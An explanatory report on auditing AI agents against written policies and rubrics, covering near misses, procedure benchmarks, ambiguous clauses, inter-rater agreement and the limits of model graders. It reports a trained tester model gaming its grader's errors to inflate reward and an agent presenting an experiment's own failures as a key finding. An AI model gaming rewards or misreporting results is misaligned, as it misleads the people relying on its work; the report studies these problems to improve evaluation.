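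Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each attempted 50 tasks four times. Near misses made up 8 to 17% of the runs that changed data. This rate is well below Cao and colleagues' figures, partly because it includes only skipped lookups, not false statements or forbidden actions.

The rate also depends on the tools available. Agents most often skipped the flight status lookup, a tool the researchers added because the benchmark had no dedicated way to check status. The method also accepts a flight search, which gives agents the same information.

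Whether a near miss breaks the policy depends on what the clause requires. If the clause says "The booking must be less than 24 hours old," a run in which the agent skips the date check still complies when the customer is honest about the booking's age. The same run violates a clause that says "The agent must verify the booking date." The operator has to decide which of these it means. The second is the sensible choice for a rule that dishonest customers have a reason to exploit.

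One author labelled about 400 runs by hand, and search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with every label. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex for the same purpose also found every real near miss, but only 35 to 41% of the cases it flagged were genuine, because it often failed to find a lookup that was in the trace. If the researchers had relied on that code without checking it against the hand labels, they would have reported a near-miss rate more than twice the true one.

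### Grading against a whole procedure

Some organisations prescribe the full sequence of steps as well as individual rules. A lender may require an identity check, a credit check, a financial assessment and a risk assessment, in that order, before any decision on a loan. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a benchmark for procedures like this. It represents each procedure as a graph. Each node is a task with its tools, and each arrow has a condition for moving to the next task, such as an acceptable risk level.

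A language model drafted ten of these graphs. Five contact-centre workers reviewed each one for logic, coherence and suitable difficulty, and a graph passed only if all five approved it on all three criteria. Four graphs passed, and the benchmark uses three of them, covering telecom, online shopping and loans. Software then listed every path through each graph and turned the paths into 703 test conversations. In some conversations, the customer lacks a required detail or a tool fails, and the correct behaviour is to stop.

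The User Journey Coverage Score compares the agent's tool calls with the expected sequence. A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or out of order. If the sequence matches, the score is the share of arguments that the agent got right. The benchmark averages this score over all conversations.

GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.56 when it received the whole procedure at once and 0.72 when software gave it one node at a time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65 with the same node-by-node guidance. With the full procedure in its instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.87 on ordinary conversations but only 0.31 when the customer lacked a required detail. Evidently, an agent can follow a procedure in ordinary conversations and still continue when it should stop.

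This scoring can fail an agent for taking a legitimate route that the designer didn't foresee, which is the main objection to checking steps. Under JourneyBench's rule, an agent that looks up a booking twice gets the same zero as one that approves a loan without a risk assessment. Cuadron and colleagues found that extra lookups do little harm to the final result, so we learn little about how good an agent is by failing a run over one.

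The objection is sound against fixed sequences but weaker against rules written as conditions. The approval predicate requires only that an approval come before the payment. Rabinovich and colleagues accept any lookup that supplies the needed fact. The 186-dollar booking shows that end-state checks can penalise unforeseen routes too. An operator should therefore score a complete sequence only where the written procedure prescribes one, and elsewhere write each rule as narrowly as the clause allows.

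### Ambiguous and conflicting clauses

The other objection is that policies are too unclear to grade against. There is good evidence that readers interpret policies differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. Each model judged whether 5,000 responses complied. Pairs of models agreed on 68 to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several graders beyond what chance would produce, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

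Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the text rather than from mistakes. In one, a response explained how a bank might assess loan risk. Claude accepted it as an educational example, while o3 flagged it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. The document also contained conflicts, such as between the instruction to assume good intentions and the limits on dangerous information.

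These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary business policy. The researchers generated their scenarios to force a choice between two values, and the Model Spec covers every subject a user might raise, while a refund policy is narrower. Even so, a single clause can change a result substantially. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of one agent's data-changing calls in the airline tasks broke the policy when each change needed its own confirmation from the customer. For the same agent, the figure was 36.8% when one confirmation could cover a batch of changes.

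An operator can resolve much of this by writing down its interpretations of the policy. Each entry would give the clause, the question, the answer, the reason, the date and the person who decided. For the fee rule, the question is whether the agent must mention the fee before it pays. Under the airline's October claim, a mention at any point in the same run is enough, and an entry recording that choice would let the auditor see who made it and when. Entries also have to state which clause prevails when two conflict, and whether the agent may go ahead when the policy doesn't cover an action.

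Some ambiguities in the policy will appear only during grading, when the evaluator already knows which reading favours the agent. Marking the run "ambiguous" and reporting the result under both readings is safer than letting the evaluator choose one. The policy owner's eventual decision should apply only to later runs. "Ambiguous" should be a separate verdict from "undecidable", because better logs can't fix an unclear clause.

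*Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia et al., 2026) gives a formula for reporting unresolved outcomes that also works here. If y of n runs pass and u are unresolved, the true pass rate lies between y/n and (y + u)/n. Suppose 860 of the airline's 900 refunds comply under either reading of the clause, 15 under neither, and 25 depend on the reading. The airline would report compliance between 95.6% and 98.3%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the airline needs to rewrite the clause.

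### When the policy changes

Verifiers go out of date when the policy changes, so the evaluator should store each one with the policy version and the interpretations it implements. Even if the evaluator grades each run under the version in force at the time, it still needs an interpretation for cases where the policy changes during a run. If the airline raises its threshold to 300 dollars at noon, the airline must decide which version governs a 255-dollar refund that the agent requested at 11:58 and paid at 12:03.

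Small edits to a policy can have unintended effects. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorising agents' actions, tested 67 systematic alterations of its policies. Of these, 22 blocked legitimate work, five allowed something that should have been forbidden, and two did both. The results show that a policy can pass a check for forbidden actions and still stop the agent from doing its job, but because the alterations were artificial, the proportions don't predict how often a real revision goes wrong.

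Yuan and colleagues recommend testing two groups of tasks after every change: tasks the change should affect and tasks it shouldn't. With the new threshold, a 255-dollar refund should no longer need approval. A 350-dollar refund should still need it, a 150-dollar refund should still go through without it, and the agent must still mention the fee in every case. An evaluator who tested only the 255-dollar refund wouldn't notice if the edit had removed the approval rule entirely.

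Errors of this kind can last. Yuan and colleagues had a model rewrite an agent's stored instructions in a series of 16 updates. In one series, a mistake made at the eighth update persisted through the fifteenth and was included in a saved copy meant for restoring an earlier state. Checking only whether each update achieved its own purpose would have missed the mistake.

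## The case for judging quality against a rubric

Code can confirm that the airline paid 255 dollars, but not that the agent explained the refund well. Customer messages, reports, designs and advice have no single correct version. Two good messages about the same refund may be worded very differently, and a message with every required figure may still confuse the customer. Supporters of rubrics argue that the standard for judging such work must come from someone competent in it, such as the customer-service manager who would otherwise have to approve the message.

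If a manager grades a message only as "good" or "bad", an auditor has little to check, because the verdict doesn't record whether the manager objected to the tone, the length or a missing number. A rubric puts the manager's standard in writing and splits it into items, so someone else can grade the same message and compare verdicts with the manager's item by item.

### Building a rubric

The airline could start by giving several experienced staff the same 20 messages and asking each what they would accept or reject, and why. They then have to merge their lists. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators each wrote their own rubric for the same business cases, with an average of 10.7 items per rubric. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case the scores ranged from 0 to 100%. Some annotators split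 the work into finer items than others, or gave partial credit where others gave none.

The next step is to rewrite each item so that a grader can answer yes or no by pointing to something in the message. "The tone is professional" fails this test because two graders can disagree about the same sentence and neither can show the other why. If the staff who proposed the item explain that they had seen messages scolding customers for cancelling, it can be rewritten as "No sentence blames the customer for cancelling."

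Finally, the staff set weights and a pass mark, and add examples close to the line between yes and no.

| Item | Example that meets it | Example that fails it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message gives the correct refund amount | "You will receive 255 dollars" | "Your refund is on its way" | 3 |
| The message explains that the airline kept a 45-dollar fee | "We kept 45 dollars of your fare as a cancellation fee" | "Fees may apply" | 3 |
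| The message gives a date or number of days for the money to arrive | "Within five working days" | "Soon" | 2 |
| The message explains how to dispute the fee | "Reply here if the fee looks wrong" | "Thank you for your understanding" | 1 |
| No sentence blames the customer for cancelling | "You cancelled on the day of travel, so the fee applies" | "You would have kept your money if you had planned better" | 1 |

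With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, a message can't pass without the amount and the fee, but it can pass without telling the customer how to dispute the fee. Adding up points is only one way to combine items.

Without the examples in the last row, one grader might treat any mention of the customer's own cancellation as blame. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators applied the same rubrics and then compared notes. Some of their disagreements came from underspecified criteria, which better wording can fix, but others came from subjective readings and may persist even with clearer criteria.

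The repair also creates a gap, because a cold, stiff message that blames nobody now gets the point for tone. *Into the Unknown* (2026) measured similar gaps in rubrics for grading scientific papers written by AI. The rubrics, completed before the scientists had seen any of the papers, covered 97% of the major weaknesses that the scientists later identified as reviewers. For criticisms of quality and impact, coverage averaged 89% per paper. Only 75% of all those criticisms were covered, because the gaps were concentrated in the papers that drew the most criticism. An operator can fill some of these gaps by asking graders to note any serious fault that no rubric item covers.

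Graders also need evidence to check the agent's message against. "You will receive 255 dollars within five working days" meets two of the items even if the agent never made the payment, so the grader should see the payment record too. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, an expert cell biologist answered "yes" only if something in the run's folder showed that the agent had met the item, and "no" if a claim had nothing to support it.

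The biologist could also skip an item that didn't apply or that couldn't be decided from the folder. Of the 105 items, 13 were skipped in at least half the runs in which they appeared. One of these was about whether the agent had respected the user's restrictions on tools, in runs where the user had set none. An auditable rubric should have separate answers for "does not apply" and "undecidable".

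### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to measure whether two people grade alike with the same rubric is raw agreement, the share of their verdicts that match. This measure is misleading when most runs pass.

| | Manager B: pass | Manager B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A: pass | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Manager A: fail | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The managers agree on 92 messages. But each of them passes 94% of messages, so they would agree often even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would pass the same message 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and fail it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, which makes 88.72% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

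κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

Kappa is this low because the managers rarely agree about failures. Of the ten messages that at least one manager failed, both failed only two. If each manager had passed half of all the messages and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

Published results show the same effect. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority of human reviewers in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. One of the model graders in *BIABench* matched the biologist more often, in 87% of cases, but its kappa was about the same, at 0.66. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement in *BIABench* and 50% in *ImpactBench*.

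Kappa can also mislead when failures are very rare. If each manager fails one message out of 100, and they choose different ones, they agree on 98% of messages but kappa is slightly below zero. Two disputed messages are too few to show whether the managers can recognise a bad one. An evaluator should publish the four counts along with kappa, and test agreement on a sample with many bad messages. The evaluator should also disclose how the sample was chosen, since kappa depends on the share of messages that pass.

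### How far experts agree

Recent studies of agreement between graders report everything from near unanimity to no measurable agreement. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three domain experts separately graded each piece of work without knowing which model had produced it. They marked every criterion pass or fail and gave a written reason, and pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of the verdicts. This figure is raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, so how impressive it is depends on how many criteria the agents failed.

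Other studies correct for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for graded scales and for more than two graders. Two writing tutors in *iRULER* (2026) reached an alpha of at least 0.80 on every criterion and 0.96 on the total score. Because agreement can be higher on the total than on individual criteria, an auditor should ask for both.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports a more useful test for auditing, because the two experts who applied its written standards had not helped develop them. On about 150 sources not used to calibrate the automated grader, their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for classifying the type of source and 0.69 on a second standard, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

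Overall impressions were much less consistent in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), where two experts rated the overall quality of agents' work on a cancer-research task. The intraclass correlation between their ratings, which would be 1 if the ratings were identical, was −0.15. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point advantage of agents with added skills over those without. The sample was small, and the correlation can turn negative when the outputs are of similar quality. Even so, ratings this noisy can't support a claim that the added skills improved the work.

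These results suggest that experts agree more when they share a specific standard, but the comparison is rough because the studies differ in subject, graders and measures. *RubricsTree* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, though for an automated grader. Yes/no items raised the grader's agreement with medical experts from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79.

Reviewers still disagree about some items even when they share a standard. In *ImpactBench*, several people rated the same conversations on four measures, and they agreed least about "scaffolded learning". An operator should calculate agreement for each item, then reword or drop the ones experts still disagree about. If such an item is too important to drop, the operator can report both verdicts.

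### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents against the standard it applies to its own staff. The idea came from its earlier piece, *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and tracking how well AI does them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the design of the October 2026 round. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

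The rubric in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

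One fault they found shows why the work needs a competent reader. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the 22% figure was correct, but only someone who understood the experiment could notice that the conclusion was wrong.

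*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in the November round. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high rank on that index therefore doesn't guarantee work that Epoch would accept.

The lack of passes is partly due to the choice of tasks, since Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The standard is also Epoch's own, and another employer might accept some of the same work. The result therefore applies only to work at Epoch, but it is still auditable if the rubric and the graded outputs are available.

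### Separating the file from the quality of the work

A low rubric score doesn't show whether an agent delivered nothing, delivered the wrong thing or stopped to ask a question. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) distinguishes these cases by collecting three kinds of evidence about agents' design work. The last column applies the same questions to the refund message.

| Evidence | Question about a design | Question about the refund message |
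|---|---|---|
| Structural | Do the right files exist, in the right number, size and format? | Did the agent send a readable message? |
| Semantic | Did the agent make the requested change and preserve the rest? | Does the message explain the refund and the fee correctly? |
| Workflow | Is this the final version, a draft, or is the agent waiting for the client? | Has the agent paid, or is it waiting for approval? |

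The benchmark has 35 design briefs, some of which the agents attempted under several conditions, for a total of 43 runs per agent. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, completed all 43. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 35 and ran out of time on the rest. Both agents had scores for 28 of the core conditions. Every run received full structural marks, but semantic checks flagged at least one violation in 11 of Codex's runs and five of Claude Code's.

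A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced these flags and no independent expert confirmed them, so they should not be read as failure rates. In their own inspection, Pan and Wang found cases where the brief may be at fault. In one, the client chose a packaging concept and asked for a different shade of green. Codex recoloured a sample showing two products, while Claude Code produced all five products in the range. The original brief required all five once the client had chosen a concept, but the test software told agents to make only the requested change. A grader can't fairly fail Codex for the missing three until someone decides which instruction takes priority.

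In another case, neither agent produced a new image in the final round, but both reported this and asked the client for a decision. A rubric that covered only whether the image existed would give them the same grade as an agent that falsely claimed to have finished. Separate workflow evidence records the difference, though a designer is needed to judge whether stopping was justified.

### When criteria change during grading

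The main objection to rubrics is that people don't fully know their criteria until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in people grading language model outputs and called it criteria drift. They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also treats criteria as something people discover by working with outputs, and criticises tools that require criteria in advance.

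Deciding when to write a rubric is awkward for auditing, because one written before anyone reads the outputs may leave out what matters most, while one written afterwards may be shaped, even unintentionally, to favour a particular agent. It is also unclear why people revise their criteria after reading outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability at that stage, and raises the question of whether they had discovered what they cared about or were reacting to those particular outputs. Testing the revised rubric on a fresh set of outputs would help to settle this, because a criterion that fits only the first set will rarely apply to the new one.

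Pan and Wang's results show how much revising the rules can change scores. They had a model regrade seven pairs of older outputs under revised rules. Two written reports that had scored 16 and 68 out of 100 both rose to 100 under rules suited to reports. The revision may well have been right, but it eliminated a 52-point gap without any change in the work. Pan and Wang also changed the pass rule after scoring Codex and before running Claude Code, which turned one of Codex's failures into a pass. They disclosed this change, so readers can reverse it.

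Evaluators can answer this objection by following the government network's rule, which is to refine a rubric only on data that they don't use for the reported results. For the airline's messages, that would work as follows.

1. Before anyone reads the messages, divide them at random into a development set and a test set.
2. Have the staff grade batches of the development set and revise the rubric as they go. After each change, they record the reason and regrade the earlier batches.
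3. Ask two people who did not write the rubric to grade another development batch, and reword the items on which they disagree.
4. When a new batch no longer leads to changes, freeze the items, examples, weights and pass mark.
5. Have experts who don't know which agent or version wrote each message grade the test set.

Pan and Wang recommend much the same for the next stage of their work. They would write the acceptance rules from disputed cases, freeze those rules, and then have blinded experts grade a separate sample that includes outputs the model grader did not flag.

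Graders may still find a serious fault in a test message that no rubric item covers, such as a promise of a second refund. The airline should then report the score under the frozen rubric, describe the fault next to it, and add an item for it to the next version. It needs new messages to test that version, because the old test set has influenced the rubric.

A frozen rubric also goes out of date. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the model or its instructions can change the outputs and therefore the criteria. A new version of the refund agent might stop blaming customers but start burying the fee in a long apology, which none of the five items would catch. The staff would have to read a new development set and revise the rubric. To compare the two versions of the agent fairly, they would also have to grade both under the revised rubric, which is possible only if the airline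 has kept the old messages.

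## Whether a language model can be trusted to grade

Someone has to apply the rubric to every message, and people are slow at it. If one of the airline's 900 October conversations contained a promise of a second refund, staff who read 50 at random would have about a 6% chance of finding it. A language model can read all 900 cheaply. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) paid $5.10 for a small model to grade 2,160 customer-service runs twice each against the full policy.

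A model grader's mistakes are hard to see. It can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict and repeat the same mistake across thousands of runs. Grading each run twice doesn't expose a mistake the grader makes both times. When Im's grader did not have the policy text, it gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of the runs but agreed with τ²-bench's own scoring on only 56.2%.

### PROBE

The clearest warning comes from *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which develops a tester that finds broken rules by talking to an agent. The agent books flights in a simulated airline and has eight tools and 20 rules, which the paper calls policies. The tester, a small language model, plays the customer and sees only the conversation. In training, it earns a reward when the agent breaks a rule, with more for serious rules and less for repeats.

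Code checks 16 of the agent's 20 rules. During training, a model grader decided the other four, which seemed to need judgement: the agent should mention premium options, suggest a return flight, get explicit confirmation before it books or changes anything, and never reveal internal pricing codes. Across 50 test conversations, the best trained testers got the agent to break 12 of the rules at least once. A larger model without the training got it to break seven.

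Two of the paper's authors then labelled 208 instances of the four rules by hand and disagreed on one (a Cohen's kappa of 0.985). The grader matched their labels on only 39.6% of the other 207, with a kappa of 0.084, which is hardly better than chance.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Grader: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The grader caught 38 of the 42 real violations, but it also reported 121 that weren't there. All its flags for missing confirmation were false in this sample. The confirmation rule applies only when the agent books, holds, changes or cancels something, which this agent hardly ever did. A line of code checking for such an action would probably have ruled out nearly all of those flags. Mishra and colleagues had originally tested the grader only for consistency, and it repeated more than 90% of its labels when they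 ran it again.

One version of the tester then learned to exploit the errors when trained with GRPO, a method that favours whichever of several attempts earned the most reward. Its flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, and code confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues saw no such rise with DPO, a method that depends only on which attempts scored best and worst, but one experiment is weak evidence that DPO is safe.

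Re-scoring everything with code lowered the best result from 60% to 55% and left the ranking of the methods unchanged. The grader's many errors had little effect because the headline figure counts a rule as broken if the agent broke it even once in 50 conversations. One real violation is enough, however many false ones the grader adds, and only the confirmation rule had no real violations. An operator that used this grader to report the share of compliant cases would have been far off, because it flagged 77% of the labelled instances, while people flagged 20%.

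This evidence has two weaknesses. Both annotators knew the project, and the code that replaced the grader may miss violations that depend on meaning, such as an agent describing an internal price tier in its own words.

The code-only scoring also shows how little a fixed test can find. A suite of scripted customer conversations triggered one of the 20 rules. It triggered 11 only when its authors wrote each script knowing what would trigger the rule. A clean result from scripts is therefore weak evidence of compliance, since they may never have created the situation in which the agent goes wrong.

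### Graders that pass too much

Im's grader, by contrast, was too lenient. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automated verdict, and Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160. In 39.9% of runs, the grader passed work that the people had failed, and in 1.8% it failed work that they had passed. The people failed about 43% of runs overall, so the grader passed more than nine in ten of those.

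Eleven of the labelled runs contained a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel. The grader passed all 11, and giving it the policy made no difference. It passed 10 when it had the full transcript instead of a shortened one. The strongest model Im tried passed six. When given the policy, that model failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

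Im also tried a rule in code that compares whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. It caught all 11 too, but it was almost certain to, because an unexpected change was part of the definition of the group. The rule also needs an answer key. Even the two people agreed poorly on policy compliance in general (a kappa of 0.31 after they had clarified the criterion), so Im's figures are more reliable on whether the agent handled the task than on whether it complied with policy.

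Sometimes a model grader notices a fault, but the evaluation's final result doesn't show it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the model grader noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart.

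The rubric gave the grader only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The grader put 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. This didn't affect the result, because the software that decided pass or fail never used the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke one of a few fixed checks. An auditor should therefore check whether the grader's complaints are right and also trace a few of them through to the final verdict.

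### What the better graders have in common

In other studies, graders worked well on agent traces. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader built at Microsoft for agents that use websites. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.7, and wrongly passed 1 to 8% of failed runs. Two earlier graders wrongly passed at least 22% and 45%. On phone tasks, the grader in *iPrefBench* (2026) matched people on 95.7% of rubric criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which labels the kinds of error in agents' reasoning, the model agreed with people on 88.0% of labels, and the people agreed with each other on 86.8%.

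The successful graders mostly answer narrow questions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas between 0.84 and 0.92 for a grader that checks one subgoal at a time, with notes on what to look for, although these figures count ambiguous cases as agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found strong agreement on checks such as which files an agent had read. Its graders struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, which requires tracking every action in a long log. Matters of taste are also harder to grade. The grader in *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data over time, matched a person on 98.4% of verdicts about factual claims but 76.0% of those about quality.

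Even when the question is narrow, the grader needs to see the evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared grades from people, code and a model on the same 120 desktop tasks. Code agreed with the people on 113 tasks. The model agreed with them on only 95, partly because it saw just a small window of the terminal and had to guess the rest. Rosset and colleagues deal with this by choosing the most relevant screenshots from the whole run separately for each criterion. For the airline's refund, a grader that received a shortened trace without the approval log could not tell whether the supervisor's approval came before the payment.

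How the rubric is written also matters. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement in kappa to better rubrics. Their grader writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit the criteria to the agent's behaviour. They tested each design against human labels and needed 32 experiments over three weeks to get from almost no agreement to a kappa of 0.7. That result applies to their grader on that kind of task, and another operator can't assume it will carry over.

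Rare violations are the hardest case to grade, even for strong models. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 graded 30 runs from the ClawsBench benchmark. The committee agreed with people on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations, and kappa was 0.14. Five violations are too few to estimate how often such a committee misses one.

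### Correcting the pass rate

An operator can measure its grader's errors and allow for them. People label a sample of runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the operator counts how often the grader passed the good runs and the bad ones. Suppose the airline's sample has 100 good runs and 100 bad ones, and the grader passed 98 of the good runs and 40 of the bad ones. The grader also passed 810 of October's 900 runs, or 90%.

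Those passes are a mixture. If t is the true share of good runs, then 0.98t + 0.40(1 − t) = 0.90, and solving for t gives:

t = (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) ≈ 0.86

The true share of good runs is the grader's overall pass rate minus its pass rate on bad runs, divided by its pass rate on good runs minus its pass rate on bad runs. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

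For the airline, it implies that about 50 of the 810 passes were bad runs and about 16 of the 90 fails were good runs, but it doesn't identify them. That is enough to support a claim of 85% compliance, but not a claim that no payment ever came before its approval.

### The added uncertainty

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the 98% and the 40% are themselves estimates from 100 runs each. Write p for the graded pass rate over n runs, g for the pass rate on m₁ good runs and b for the pass rate on m₀ bad runs. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

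[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² g(1 − g)/m₁ ] / (g − b)²

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty from the October runs, the labelled bad runs and the labelled good runs. Dividing by (g − b)² magnifies all of them. For the airline, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 80 to 92%. Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples gives 81 to 94%. If the airline had ignored the grader's errors, it would have reported 90%, with a range of 88 to 92%, which is narrower but excludes the corrected estimate.

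More labels narrow the range, and it matters which runs they cover. Most of the airline's runs are good, so a small error in the 98% has a large effect. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work, people would label roughly twice as many good runs as bad ones here. Finding enough bad runs takes some searching, since 200 runs chosen at random would include only about 28. The airline can sample some groups more heavily and weight the results afterwards, as Im did. It can't just add runs that the grader failed, because that would leave out the false passes it is trying to count.

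The airline might not need the correction at all. If the same people labelled 200 randomly chosen runs from October and ignored the grader, the range would be about 81 to 91%, slightly narrower than with the grader. More generally, Lee and colleagues found that a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone, and more often when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, was good enough, but one was on an easier benchmark.

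So with a grader like this one, I'd estimate the airline's pass rate from the human-graded sample and use the model to find runs worth reading.

### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when a grader passes good and bad runs at nearly the same rate. Im's figures imply that the small grader passed about 97% of good runs and 92% of bad ones. The difference is under five points, so an error of one point in the graded pass rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points. Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering gate is the extreme case. It flagged nothing, and they point out that such a gate gives the formula no information to use.

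A grader's error rates measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same grader mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. The grader's pass rates on right and wrong answers were 38 points apart for one model and nine points apart for the other. Using one model's error rates to correct both can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the corrected result ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to agent runs, so if the airline wants to compare two versions of its agent, it needs labelled runs from both.

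Correcting a model's verdicts with a small labelled sample can require a large assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs of items from peer reviews to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that the correction works only if the model's error rates are constant across all those pairs.

### Why nine graders are worth about two

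Another common remedy is to have several models vote. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would rarely be wrong. But graders tend to fail on the same items, and a formula from survey sampling shows the cost:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together.

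*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

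The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models agreed on 319 of the original pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Nine independent graders with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

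Kohli's tasks were short, and some of the pairs are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too, so the correlation on agent traces could be higher or lower. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, found a similar result, with 21 combinations of model and prompt giving about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still beat every individual grader, so a panel can be worth having. The operator should calculate r from its own labelled runs and shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as proof. A panel with two or three effective votes probably gains more from adding one code check or one human reader than from adding another model.

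### Preference for a model's own output

Models also tend to favour text that resembles their own. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a measurement of 0.520 for GPT-4, where 0 would mean no preference. GPT-4 is an old model, and its preference for its own prose doesn't establish that a current model would excuse an unapproved payment it had made. A more general concern is that an agent and a grader built on the same model may overlook the same faults. Suppose each misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, but by Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula a correlation of 0.5 raises that to 5.5%.

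The usual precaution is to pick a grader from outside the group under test. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow procedures, chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its grader for this reason. *iPrefBench* used a second grader, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to regrade every run and got consistent results. Given Kohli's figures, neither step guarantees independence, since two graders from different companies can still share an error.

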